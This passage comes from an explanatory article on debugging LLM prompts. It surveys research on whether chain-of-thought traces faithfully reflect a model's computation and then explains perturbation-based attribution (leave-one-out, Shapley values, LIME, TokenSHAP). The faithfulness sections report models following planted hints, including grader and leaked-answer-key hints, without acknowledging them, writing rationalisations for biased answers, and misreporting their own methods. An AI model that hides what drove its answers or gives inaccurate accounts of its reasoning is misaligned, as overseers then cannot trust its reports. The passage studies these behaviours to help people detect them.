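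Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they saw a marked sentence in a reasoning trace and had to choose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They also saw how the marked sentence would begin if the correct choice were removed from the trace. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither familiarity with AI reasoning nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

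One question shows why the task was so hard. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence gives the length of each sprint. The right answer was a filler sentence about breaking the problem down step by step, although the natural choice is the earlier sentence that contains the same figure. The filler sentence was right because, without it, the model went on to write about what it should find first.

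It is also risky to apply this finding to debugging, since the model in this example might well have reached the same total by either route. Levy and colleagues measured whether a sentence affected the wording of a later one, but a developer usually cares about the final answer. The 29% figure should discourage anyone who hopes to follow a model's process by reading its chain-of-thought, but it doesn't directly show how often a developer would misjudge the cause of a wrong refund.

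Du and colleagues did measure the effect on the final answer, although their readers were language models and not people. They define the importance of a step as its advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the prompt plus the reasoning so far, and *a* now stands for the next step. *V*(*s*) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same probability after the step is added. If a step raises the probability from 52% to 94%, its advantage is 0.42. Those figures come from a real trace, in which the model raised the possibility that it had put a point in the wrong place and found a sign error. An earlier, very similar sentence about whether it had set up the problem wrongly had no effect.

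The researchers estimated these probabilities by letting the model continue 50 times from each step. They used 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with ten responses to each problem from each of three Qwen3 models. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, only about 2% of steps met this standard.

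Four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters then tried to identify the consequential steps from the text alone. Two of them had also written traces for the study. All four did better than chance, but on problems from the main test set even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. Du and colleagues also trained versions of these models for the task and tested them on responses held out from training, with the following results.

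| | Traces with a wrong answer | Traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 0.5% of steps that the judge ranked highest, how many were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| The most that the noise in the estimates would allow | 61–62% | 72% |

For debugging, the column about wrong answers matters more, and its results are better than the paper's title might suggest. A trained judge could point to a few steps worth reading first. But accuracy fell to about half the possible maximum when the judge had to pick out 2% of the steps instead of 0.5%. The researchers also suspect that part of the success is spurious, because the step that states a wrong answer is often consequential and easy to spot. A developer who already knows the answer is wrong learns little from seeing that step flagged.

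Measuring each step's importance directly avoids the problem of misreading, but it takes a lot of computation. At 50 continuations per step, a trace of 100 steps takes 5,000 runs. The developer also needs the full text of the reasoning.

### A trace that mentions only the 30-day rule

Suppose the model writes this trace for the jacket: "The item arrived 10 days ago. Customers can get a refund within 30 days. This customer should get a refund." Suppose too that the model did rely on sentence A in this run, as the trace suggests. The trace is short and contains no false statement about the delivery date or the 30-day rule, so the developer has nothing to search for.

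The developer deletes A and runs the case again. The model still answers REFUND, because sentence C is enough without A. The trace left out C, so it was incomplete by the strict standard of Barez and colleagues. But a trace describes a single run on the original prompt. Even if it accurately describes how the model used A in that run, it may not show what the model would do without A.

Measuring the importance of each step wouldn't have helped, because the model answers REFUND on every run of this case. The probability of that answer is already 1 before the trace begins, so every step has an advantage of 0. The developer has to change the prompt to find the effect of C.

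The trace never mentions the final-sale rule, which is a useful clue. A developer who compares the trace with the shop's policy may notice this and reword B, which is the right sentence to repair. The clue isn't conclusive, because the model could have taken B into account without writing about it, or the sentence that mentioned it could have been left out of a summary. But it takes only a few runs to reword B and see whether the answer changes.

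Collecting several traces before editing the prompt would also help. The wording can vary from run to run even when the answer doesn't, so one trace might mention the delivery date and another the customer's loyalty. If both A and C come up across ten traces, the developer has reason to suspect that deleting only one won't be enough to change the answer. Asking the model to cite numbered sentences would make these mentions easier to count (see "Testing an explanation by editing the prompt").

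## Whether the written reasoning matches what produced the answer

The usual argument for reading a trace as an explanation is short:

1. The model writes the trace before it answers.
2. The model computes the answer from an input that contains the trace.
3. So the trace gives the reasons for the answer.

Statements 1 and 2 are true of any model that reasons before answering, but statement 3 doesn't follow from them. The prompt is also in the input, so the model may take the answer from the prompt and make little use of the trace. Or the model may use the trace, but the trace may leave out something that led the model to write it that way. For example, a trace that discusses the jacket customer's loyalty but leaves out sentence A is consistent with statements 1 and 2.

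### How many researchers rely on traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues tried to estimate how many AI researchers rely on statement 3. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, as of June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought in the abstract and had at least eight pages. GPT-4o then sorted the papers into five levels using excerpts. Papers at the lowest level don't claim that chain-of-thought makes a model easier to interpret. Papers at the top two levels contain a method or safety argument that depends on that claim and would fail if traces didn't reflect the model's computation.

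GPT-4o put 217 papers, or 21.7%, in the top two levels. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%. Diagnosing a model's errors by reading its traces, as a developer might do with the refund prompt, was one practice that qualified a paper for these levels.

The true share may be a good deal lower than 21.7%. The researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had put ten papers in the top two levels that the human annotator had not. If it put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, in line with its overall rate, the annotator disagreed with nearly half of its choices. Nine of the ten papers used traces inside a method, such as for a training signal, without claiming that the traces explained anything. GPT-4o may also have missed some papers, which would raise the share. Even half of 21.7% would be about one paper in nine, though the sample covers only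 papers about chain-of-thought.

### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues count a trace as a faithful explanation only if it meets four conditions. The examples in the table apply these conditions to the refund prompt.

| Condition | What it requires | A trace for the jacket that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | The trace includes the jacket's colour, but the answer would be the same for any colour |
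| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the reasoning and not from something else | The trace argues from loyalty, but the model would have answered REFUND whatever it had written |
| Completeness | The trace includes every important cause | The trace cites the 30-day rule and leaves out loyalty, which would have been enough on its own |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law | "Final-sale items are not refundable, so this customer should get a refund" |

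The paper describes the conditions as jointly necessary, but it also concedes that soundness is not strictly required, because a trace can accurately record bad reasoning. A developer debugging a model that has confused "final sale" with "last chance to buy" wants a trace that contains the confusion. Debugging therefore doesn't require soundness, though it still requires the other three conditions.

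### Planting a cause and looking for it in the trace

Nobody can simply look up the true cause of an ordinary answer, so researchers plant one. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. Then they count how many of the traces acknowledge the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches

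A low rate means that traces often fail the completeness condition, since the hint changed the answer but the trace doesn't include it.

Barez and colleagues summarise the results of an early version of this test, which Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. In one variant, they rearranged multiple-choice options so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked whatever was in that position, but never mentioned the pattern in their traces. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer. Biased prompts reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

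A developer can introduce such a bias by accident. Suppose the refund prompt also contained five worked examples, all ending in REFUND. The examples might make the model more likely to answer REFUND, yet the trace for the jacket could still be entirely about loyalty or delivery dates.

Those early models reasoned only when prompted to. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the unfaithful traces in Chen and colleagues' study tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

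Leaving out a hint can do more harm when the rest of the trace is also inaccurate, as in a case from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also described by Barez and colleagues. The researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a multi-step derivation ending at 4. By examining its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. A developer who checked the derivation line by line would find the bad arithmetic and might give the model a calculator, even though the hint in the prompt had caused the error.

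### Tests on twelve open models

Most outside researchers can't repeat these tests on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.5, because the providers return only summaries. Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases in which the hint was a piece of text. (The remaining kind of hint only reordered the options, and it rarely worked.)

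Young then classified the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any trace that contained a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
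|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79% | 88% |
| All five | 70% | 83% |

In the row about the professor, the result depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Nearly every trace passed the looser test, but Claude judged that only about half of them relied on the professor's opinion. The looser test may be more useful for debugging. A developer who sees any mention of the professor can delete that sentence from the prompt and rerun the case, even if the model never wrote that the opinion had swayed it.

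By Claude's judgement, the models' scores ranged from 40% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size explained almost none of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56% and 81%.

At least three studies have run this kind of test on DeepSeek-R1, with different results. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39%. Chua and Evans found 59%, according to Barez and colleagues, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a specialised reasoning model. Young found 75%, and suggests that the increase over Chen's figure came from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. So a developer can't assume that a published rate will hold for a different prompt.

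The rates are also somewhat noisy. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a few answers may have switched by chance. If the hint didn't contribute to a switch, a trace that omits the hint is accurate.

Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This result may be closer to a developer's situation than the averages are, because most sentences in a developer's prompt are there to help. If the pattern holds outside logic puzzles, traces are most likely to leave out the instructions that shape ordinary answers.

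Developers who read only the model's final reply will see even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint, searching both the trace and the reply for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| In the reply only | 0.5% |
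| In neither | 11.8% |

So the reply contained no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme example: the words appeared in 93% of its traces and none of its replies. The search missed paraphrases and accepted words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear in any reasoning, but the gap between trace and reply is so large that better matching probably wouldn't close it. This is another reason to prefer the full trace where a developer can get it.

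### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

Hint tests look for a known cause in the trace. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead altered the trace itself. They cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the models changed their answers. According to Young's summary, how much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially from task to task. In some cases the models still reached the right answer after their reasoning was disrupted, which suggests that they hadn't needed it.

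In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its reasoning trace. They attribute this to redundancy inside the model, which may retrieve the memorised fact, calculate the root and match the problem to a similar one at the same time. If one route fails, another can produce the same answer.

Redundancy makes such tests hard to interpret. Suppose a model does decide from its trace, and the trace for the jacket gives two reasons for a refund: the item arrived 10 days ago, and the customer is loyal. Either reason is enough. A researcher who deletes only one of these steps still gets REFUND, so each step looks irrelevant when tested alone, although the two together account for the answer. Deleting only A or only C from the refund prompt misleads in the same way.

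The test can also err in the opposite direction, because the answer may change even when the deleted step played no part in producing it. An altered trace may be unlike anything the model would have written, as Barez and colleagues point out, and the model may behave unpredictably when continuing from such text.

### Mistakes that vanish and shortcuts that never appear

Sometimes a trace contains an error that has no effect on the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes made a mistake partway through and later used the right value without comment. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model calculates the third side as 16 cm, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two and gets the correct perimeter, although following the written steps would give a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues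 also found that models sometimes made nonsensical leaps on very hard competition problems and still gave the right solution.

These examples end in right answers, but the same mismatch could mislead a developer who is investigating a wrong one. Suppose the model writes in its trace that the jacket arrived 40 days ago and then continues, "This is within the 30-day window." The developer might spend an afternoon on the date-handling code. If the model had used the correct figure of 10 days all along, the fix would change the trace but not the refund. The developer can at least find this contradiction by reading the trace, without access to the weights.

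Shortcuts are harder to detect because the written reasoning can still be coherent. According to Barez and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table, in which "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" already has an approximate answer. When asked how it had got the result, it wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one.

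The study is good evidence that a model's account of its own method can be wrong, but weaker evidence against chain-of-thought traces, because the model gave this account only after it had answered.

### Whether hint tests exaggerate the problem

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider option C, find real arguments for it and choose it because of them. The trace would omit the hint but correctly describe the arguments the model used. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They also class some unfaithful traces as incomplete rather than false, which is fairly close to the critics' position.

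For debugging, though, the missing hint is usually what matters, because the developer can delete the sentence that pointed to option C but can't edit the model's arguments for it. Zaman and Srivastava's objection may justify treating the trace as a description of the model's reasoning without making it a better guide to what to change in the prompt.

The research organisation METR defended traces differently in 2025, arguing that they can be highly informative even when they are unfaithful. Barez and colleagues illustrate this kind of view with a medical model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis. But Barez and colleagues worry that doctors may come to trust such explanations too much, and that these could hide systematic errors.

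An explanation that played no part in producing the answer is much less useful to a developer investigating a wrongful refund than to the doctor, who wants to know whether the answer is right. The developer already knows the answer is wrong and wants to know why. Such an explanation can still give the developer something to try, as the loyalty trace does by pointing to sentence C.

### When the model needs the reasoning

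A better reason to trust a trace is that the model couldn't have done the task without one. If a problem takes more computation than the model can do before it starts to answer, the model has to write out intermediate results and use them. Barez and colleagues credit this argument to several groups, including Emmons and colleagues (2025) and METR, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

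The experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this for mathematics problems, since dots in place of the reasoning gave no benefit. But Pfau and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues also describe, trained models to use meaningless filler to solve some problems they couldn't solve without it. So better accuracy when a model writes more doesn't by itself prove that the content of the text mattered.

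Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the difference in a model's internal activations. They gave Qwen 3-4B requests for music playlists, some of them hateful or harmful, and inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. They defined a "safety direction" as the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe requests, then measured how closely its activations lined up with that direction at each step after the error. The error's effect lasted for many steps in "hard" cases but soon faded in "easy" ones.

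That fits the idea that the model uses its reasoning when it needs to. However, Li and colleagues defined the hard cases as those where inserted errors made the output worse. An error that changes the output must have some effect that lasts until the output, so the result partly follows from how they chose the cases. The study also covers only one small model.

Traces can be unfaithful on hard problems too. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked human experts to judge traces from four models. The experts labelled 38% of the traces for hard logic questions as unfaithful, compared with 18% for easy ones. Many of the unfaithful traces in the study got that label because they skipped steps. When a model needs the trace to solve a problem, its answer is more likely to depend on the written reasoning, but that reasoning can still leave out part of what the model did.

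The refund prompt is relatively easy, since the model can answer REFUND without writing any reasoning. It would make more sense to rely on a chain of thought when the model has to work out partial refunds for an order with six items and three delivery dates.

### How well a detector can judge one trace

Most of these experiments measure how often traces are faithful for a given model or task. A developer usually has one failure and one trace, and wants to know whether that trace is faithful. Shen and colleagues built their benchmark to test how well existing methods can determine this.

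The benchmark contains traces from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and two closed ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts labelled each trace independently, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. They labelled 389 of the 1,183 traces in the main analysis as unfaithful.

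Traces that ended in a wrong answer were more than twice as likely to get this label:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Developers mostly read traces because something has gone wrong, so they are working with the less reliable group, the traces for wrong answers. Still, the experts labeled nearly half of these traces faithful. They counted an honest mistake as faithful, and such a trace can show the developer where the model misread the prompt.

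Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors, including simple baselines. Some alter the trace and check whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did. Others track the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which was possible only for the open models. The best detector overall was another language model instructed to read the whole trace and judge whether it was faithful.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 100. Each range covers the four sets of questions.

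| Model that wrote the traces | Judge reading the whole trace | Inserting mistakes | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68–79 | 48–67 | 35–44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65–76 | 38–59 | 35–47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51–71 | 15–46 | 10–38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–55 | 38–44 | 14–35 |

An F1 score of 50 could mean that half of the judge's warnings are false alarms and that it misses half of the unfaithful traces. If 20 out of 100 traces were unfaithful, the judge would then flag 10 of them, along with 10 faithful traces, and miss the other 10 unfaithful ones.

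The judge's accuracy on Gemini's traces leads to the same conclusion. Its verdict was right for 65% of them on logic and 72% on algebra. Only about 15–25% of traces from the stronger models were unfaithful, so a program that called every trace faithful would have been right roughly 75–85% of the time while detecting no unfaithful ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that unfaithful traces from stronger models are harder to catch because they are more convincing. The newest of the four models dates from 2025, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a current judge would do on a current model's traces.

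A trace can contain a wrong step and still be faithful, and a detector that confuses error with unfaithfulness performs worse. The study included a second judge that looked for errors in individual steps, and in most comparisons it scored below the judge that assessed the whole trace. On Llama's biomedical traces, for example, the step-level judge scored 69 and the whole-trace judge scored 79. A developer who asks a model to check a trace should therefore ask whether the trace leaves out or contradicts something, as well as whether every statement is correct.

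A more basic limitation of the labels is that the experts couldn't observe what had happened inside the models. They looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and arguments that considered only the chosen answer, so they would have labelled a coherent, balanced but false trace as faithful. The judge also works from the text, so it can agree with the experts and miss the same unfaithful traces. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't recognise faithfulness by inspection applies to the labels as much as to the detectors. The loyalty trace for the jacket would probably pass too, because nothing in its text shows that it leaves out sentence A.

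## How perturbation-based attribution scores a prompt

Whatever a trace leaves out, a developer can test the effect of sentence A by running the refund prompt without it. Perturbation-based attribution turns this kind of test into a procedure:

1. Divide the prompt into segments.
2. Make altered versions of the prompt by removing or replacing some of the segments.
3. Run the model on the original and on each altered version.
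4. Measure how much each new output differs from the original one.
5. Combine the measurements into a score for each segment.

### Choosing segments and replacements

Tokens are the smallest possible segments, but they are often a poor choice. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that says Dave lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Changing only "Palm" produces a city that doesn't exist, which may itself affect the model's output. Their software library, Captum, therefore lets developers define segments as words, phrases or sentences, and group related ones, such as a city and its state, so that they change together.

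Deleting single words can also change a rule instead of removing it. Without "not", sentence B of the refund prompt becomes "Final-sale items are refundable." The experiment would then measure the effect of the opposite rule, when the developer wanted to know the effect of having no rule.

*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens. This can give a different result from removing the whole sentence. Suppose the refund prompt contained only sentences A and B. Deleting "Customers" from A would leave "can get a refund within 30 days of delivery", and the model would probably still grant the refund. If the same were true of every other word in A, each word would score 0 and so would the sentence, even though deleting all of A would change the answer. A developer who wants to know what a sentence does should therefore remove the whole sentence.

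Replacing a segment keeps the text natural, but the score depends on the replacement. In the same two-sentence prompt, changing "30 days" to "60 days" shouldn't affect the refund for a jacket that arrived 10 days ago, while changing it to "5 days" should rule the refund out. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the context, and Captum can draw them from a list so that the score doesn't depend on a single choice.

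### Removing one sentence at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each segment in turn and puts it back before removing the next. Let *N* be the set of all segments, and let *v*(*S*) be the measured value when the prompt contains only the segments in *S*. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the score of segment *i* as:

score(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

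For the refund prompt, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the model answers REFUND and 0 if it answers NO REFUND. The customer's details and the request for an answer stay in every version. Given how the model behaves in this invented case, *v*(*S*) is 1 whenever *S* contains A or C, and 0 otherwise. The scores are:

- A: *v*(A, B, C) − *v*(B, C) = 1 − 1 = 0
- B: *v*(A, B, C) − *v*(A, C) = 1 − 1 = 0
- C: *v*(A, B, C) − *v*(A, B) = 1 − 1 = 0

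All three sentences score 0, although the model would refuse the refund if both A and C were missing. Leave-one-out can't detect this because it never removes two sentences at once.

It can also give too much credit. Naudot and colleagues describe two segments that have an effect only when both are present. Removing either one lowers the value from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the total effect.

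### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players in 1953. To apply it to a prompt, start with none of the segments and add them one at a time, crediting each with the change it makes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. The refund prompt has six:

| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
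|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Whichever of A and C comes first changes the answer to REFUND, and the other then has no effect on it. Each comes first in half of the orders.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing every order. For *n* segments, the Shapley value of segment *i* is:

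φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of segments that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of segments in the set. *n*! is the number of possible orders, which is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for three segments. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide credit among language models that work together, explains the first bracket as the fraction of orders in which the members of *S* come before *i* and all the others come after it. For sentence A, the calculation is:

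| Sentences already present | Weight | Change when A is added | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1/2. The calculation for C is the same with A and C swapped. Adding B changes nothing in any of its four rows, so B scores 0.

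The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total effect, which here is *v*(*N*) minus the value with no segments.
- Interchangeable segments get equal scores.
- A segment that never changes anything gets 0.
- If *v* is the sum of two measures, each segment's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

These conditions make the division of credit fair, but the scores still don't fully describe the model's behaviour. Suppose the model granted the refund only when A and C were both present. The Shapley values would again be 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although deleting either sentence would now stop the refund. Leave-one-out would distinguish the two cases, because it would give A and C a score of 1 each when both were needed and 0 each when either was enough. Leave-one-out scores require no extra runs if exact Shapley values are being calculated,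 since those calculations already include all the runs needed.

### LIME and SHAP

Perturbation methods for prompts descend from work on classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. As Miglani and colleagues describe it, LIME evaluates the model on many altered versions of one input, then fits a simpler model to the results. The simpler model is often linear, which means that it predicts the output by adding up a fixed amount for each segment present:

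*g*(*S*) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + the sum of *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for every segment *i* in *S*

The amounts *b*<sub>*i*</sub> serve as the attribution scores.

Fitting such a model to all eight versions of the refund prompt by least squares, with equal weight on each, gives *b*<sub>0</sub> = 0.25 and scores of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. The fitted model predicts 1.25 for the full prompt, 0.75 for A alone and 0.25 for no sentences, but the true values are 1, 1 and 0. These predictions are wrong because no sum of fixed amounts can represent "either sentence is enough".

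Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP framework unified several attribution methods under the Shapley value. Its Kernel SHAP method is a version of LIME that selects and weights the altered inputs so that the fitted scores approximate Shapley values.

### Measuring a change in generated text

A classifier assigns a probability to each label, so the value to track is the probability of the label it chose. A language model may write several paragraphs, and no single probability covers every acceptable way of wording them. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call choosing a suitable value function for generated text an open challenge.

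Dong and colleagues compare three measures, all of which compute a score by masking one token and comparing the new output with the original.

Their log-probability measure tracks the tokens of the original output, *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>*m*</sub>:

score = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [ log *p*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | original prompt) − log *p*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | altered prompt) ]

Scoring a token by how much masking it lowers the answer's log-probability can detect an influence too weak to change the answer. If masking a token lowered the probability of a one-token answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the score would be log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, even though the model would still usually give the same answer.

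The measure works less well on longer outputs because the model writes a new output for each altered prompt, and the measure compares outputs position by position. If the new output begins with an extra word, every later token shifts position. Captum avoids this by calculating the probability that the model would produce one chosen output, word for word, under each prompt.

Log-probabilities can also show the direction of an effect. Miglani and colleagues used Captum to score four worked examples in a prompt that classified a film review as positive. All four had negative Shapley values, meaning they made the answer "Positive" less likely. The only positive review among the examples had the most negative score, −0.28.

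The embedding measure requires only the output text. A separate model turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. Outputs that differ only in wording should get a low score, but "REFUND" and "NO REFUND" may also get one because they are about the same subject. The measure also counts changes in form. If the developer deleted the request to answer REFUND or NO REFUND, the model might write a long paragraph instead, and the request would get a high score even if the decision stayed the same.

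Token overlap is cruder:

score = 1 − (number of tokens that the two outputs share ÷ number of tokens in the new output)

The table applies it to the refund answers and to two sentences that *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives as an example of different wording with the same meaning. The table counts whole words as tokens and ignores capitalization.

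| Original output | New output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted radiation therapy is suggested | We suggest targeted radiation therapy | 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 |
| REFUND | NO REFUND | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 |
| NO REFUND | REFUND | 1 − 1/1 = 0 |

A harmless rewording scores 0.4, while a reversal of the shop's decision can score 0. In tests by Dong and colleagues, embedding similarity generally worked best of the three and token overlap worst (see "What attribution scores tell someone revising a prompt").

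Developers can often avoid these problems by measuring the decision they care about. If the refund prompt produced a letter to the customer, *v*(*S*) could be 1 when the letter grants a refund and 0 when it doesn't, however it is worded. Someone would have to read each letter or write a program to classify it, but the scores would then relate to the fault being debugged.

### When the provider withholds token probabilities

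The log-probability measure depends on which token probabilities the provider returns. In 2024, Dong and colleagues could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-3.5, so they had no probability for an original token when masking a word pushed it out of the top 20.

The paper describes setting the missing log-probability to zero, which means a probability of 1. If the method was implemented literally, a token that had become very unlikely would count as certain, and masking an important word could produce a negative score. Using a very low probability instead would have been safer.

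Embedding similarity, token overlap and a direct check of the decision require only the model's output text. If the answer has two possible values, the developer can also estimate the probability of each by running every version of the prompt several times and counting the answers.

### Trying only some of the combinations

Exact Shapley values require running the model on every combination of segments, and each extra segment doubles the number of runs. Sampling random orders of the segments and averaging the changes, as Captum does, reduces the work. For the refund prompt, a single order would give all the credit to whichever of A and C came first. With 100 random orders, the estimate for each would typically be within about 0.05 of the true value of 0.5.

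Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, use a different sampling scheme. Their segments can be tokens or longer pieces of text. They always run the versions that leave out exactly one segment, and add a random sample of other combinations. To compare each output with the original, they use TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. A segment's score is:

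score(*i*) = average similarity with *i* in the prompt − average similarity without *i*

They then rescale the scores so that they are comparable across prompts.

This difference of averages doesn't use the Shapley weights, and it can be misleading when the sample is small. The table shows the difference for the refund prompt before any rescaling, computed from the decision instead of TF-IDF similarity.

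| Versions included | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that leave out one sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those three, plus B alone | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.5 |
| All eight combinations | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, B appears to discourage refunds, although it has no effect. The score is negative because the one extra version happened to contain B but not A or C. A developer who saw this score might conclude that the final-sale rule was already working and only needed more emphasis.

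Horovicz and Goldshmidt report that small random samples can add noise without improving accuracy much. Their estimates became more accurate than those from the leave-one-out versions alone when they sampled at least 40% of the possible combinations. For a prompt with 20 segments, 40% is still about 419,000 runs.

Another test compared the scores of random words inserted into prompts with those of the original words. The original words scored higher by an average of 0.033 with TokenSHAP and 0.017 with randomly assigned scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be due to chance.

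Naudot and colleagues instead use a sliding window. They calculate Shapley values for a few neighbouring segments while keeping the rest of the prompt in place, then move the window along by one segment and average the results. The number of runs grows much more slowly with the length of the prompt. But a window of two sentences would give every sentence in the refund prompt a score of 0, because A and C are never in the window together, so one of them is always present and produces REFUND. Two rules that make each other redundant can be pages apart in a long prompt, so a sliding window can easily miss them.

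Xiao and colleagues look for the evidence in a source text for particular words of an answer. They avoid sampling by calculating exact Shapley values for a simpler model that predicts each word by looking up similar passages. Because the scores come from this simpler model, they may not describe how the language model used the text.

### Separating an effect from random variation

Because outputs vary from run to run, Rauba and colleagues sample several from each version of the prompt. For each word, they:

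1. find the words closest to it in meaning, using embeddings;
2. substitute each of these in turn and collect a set of outputs;
3. compare the distances between original and altered outputs with the distances within each set;
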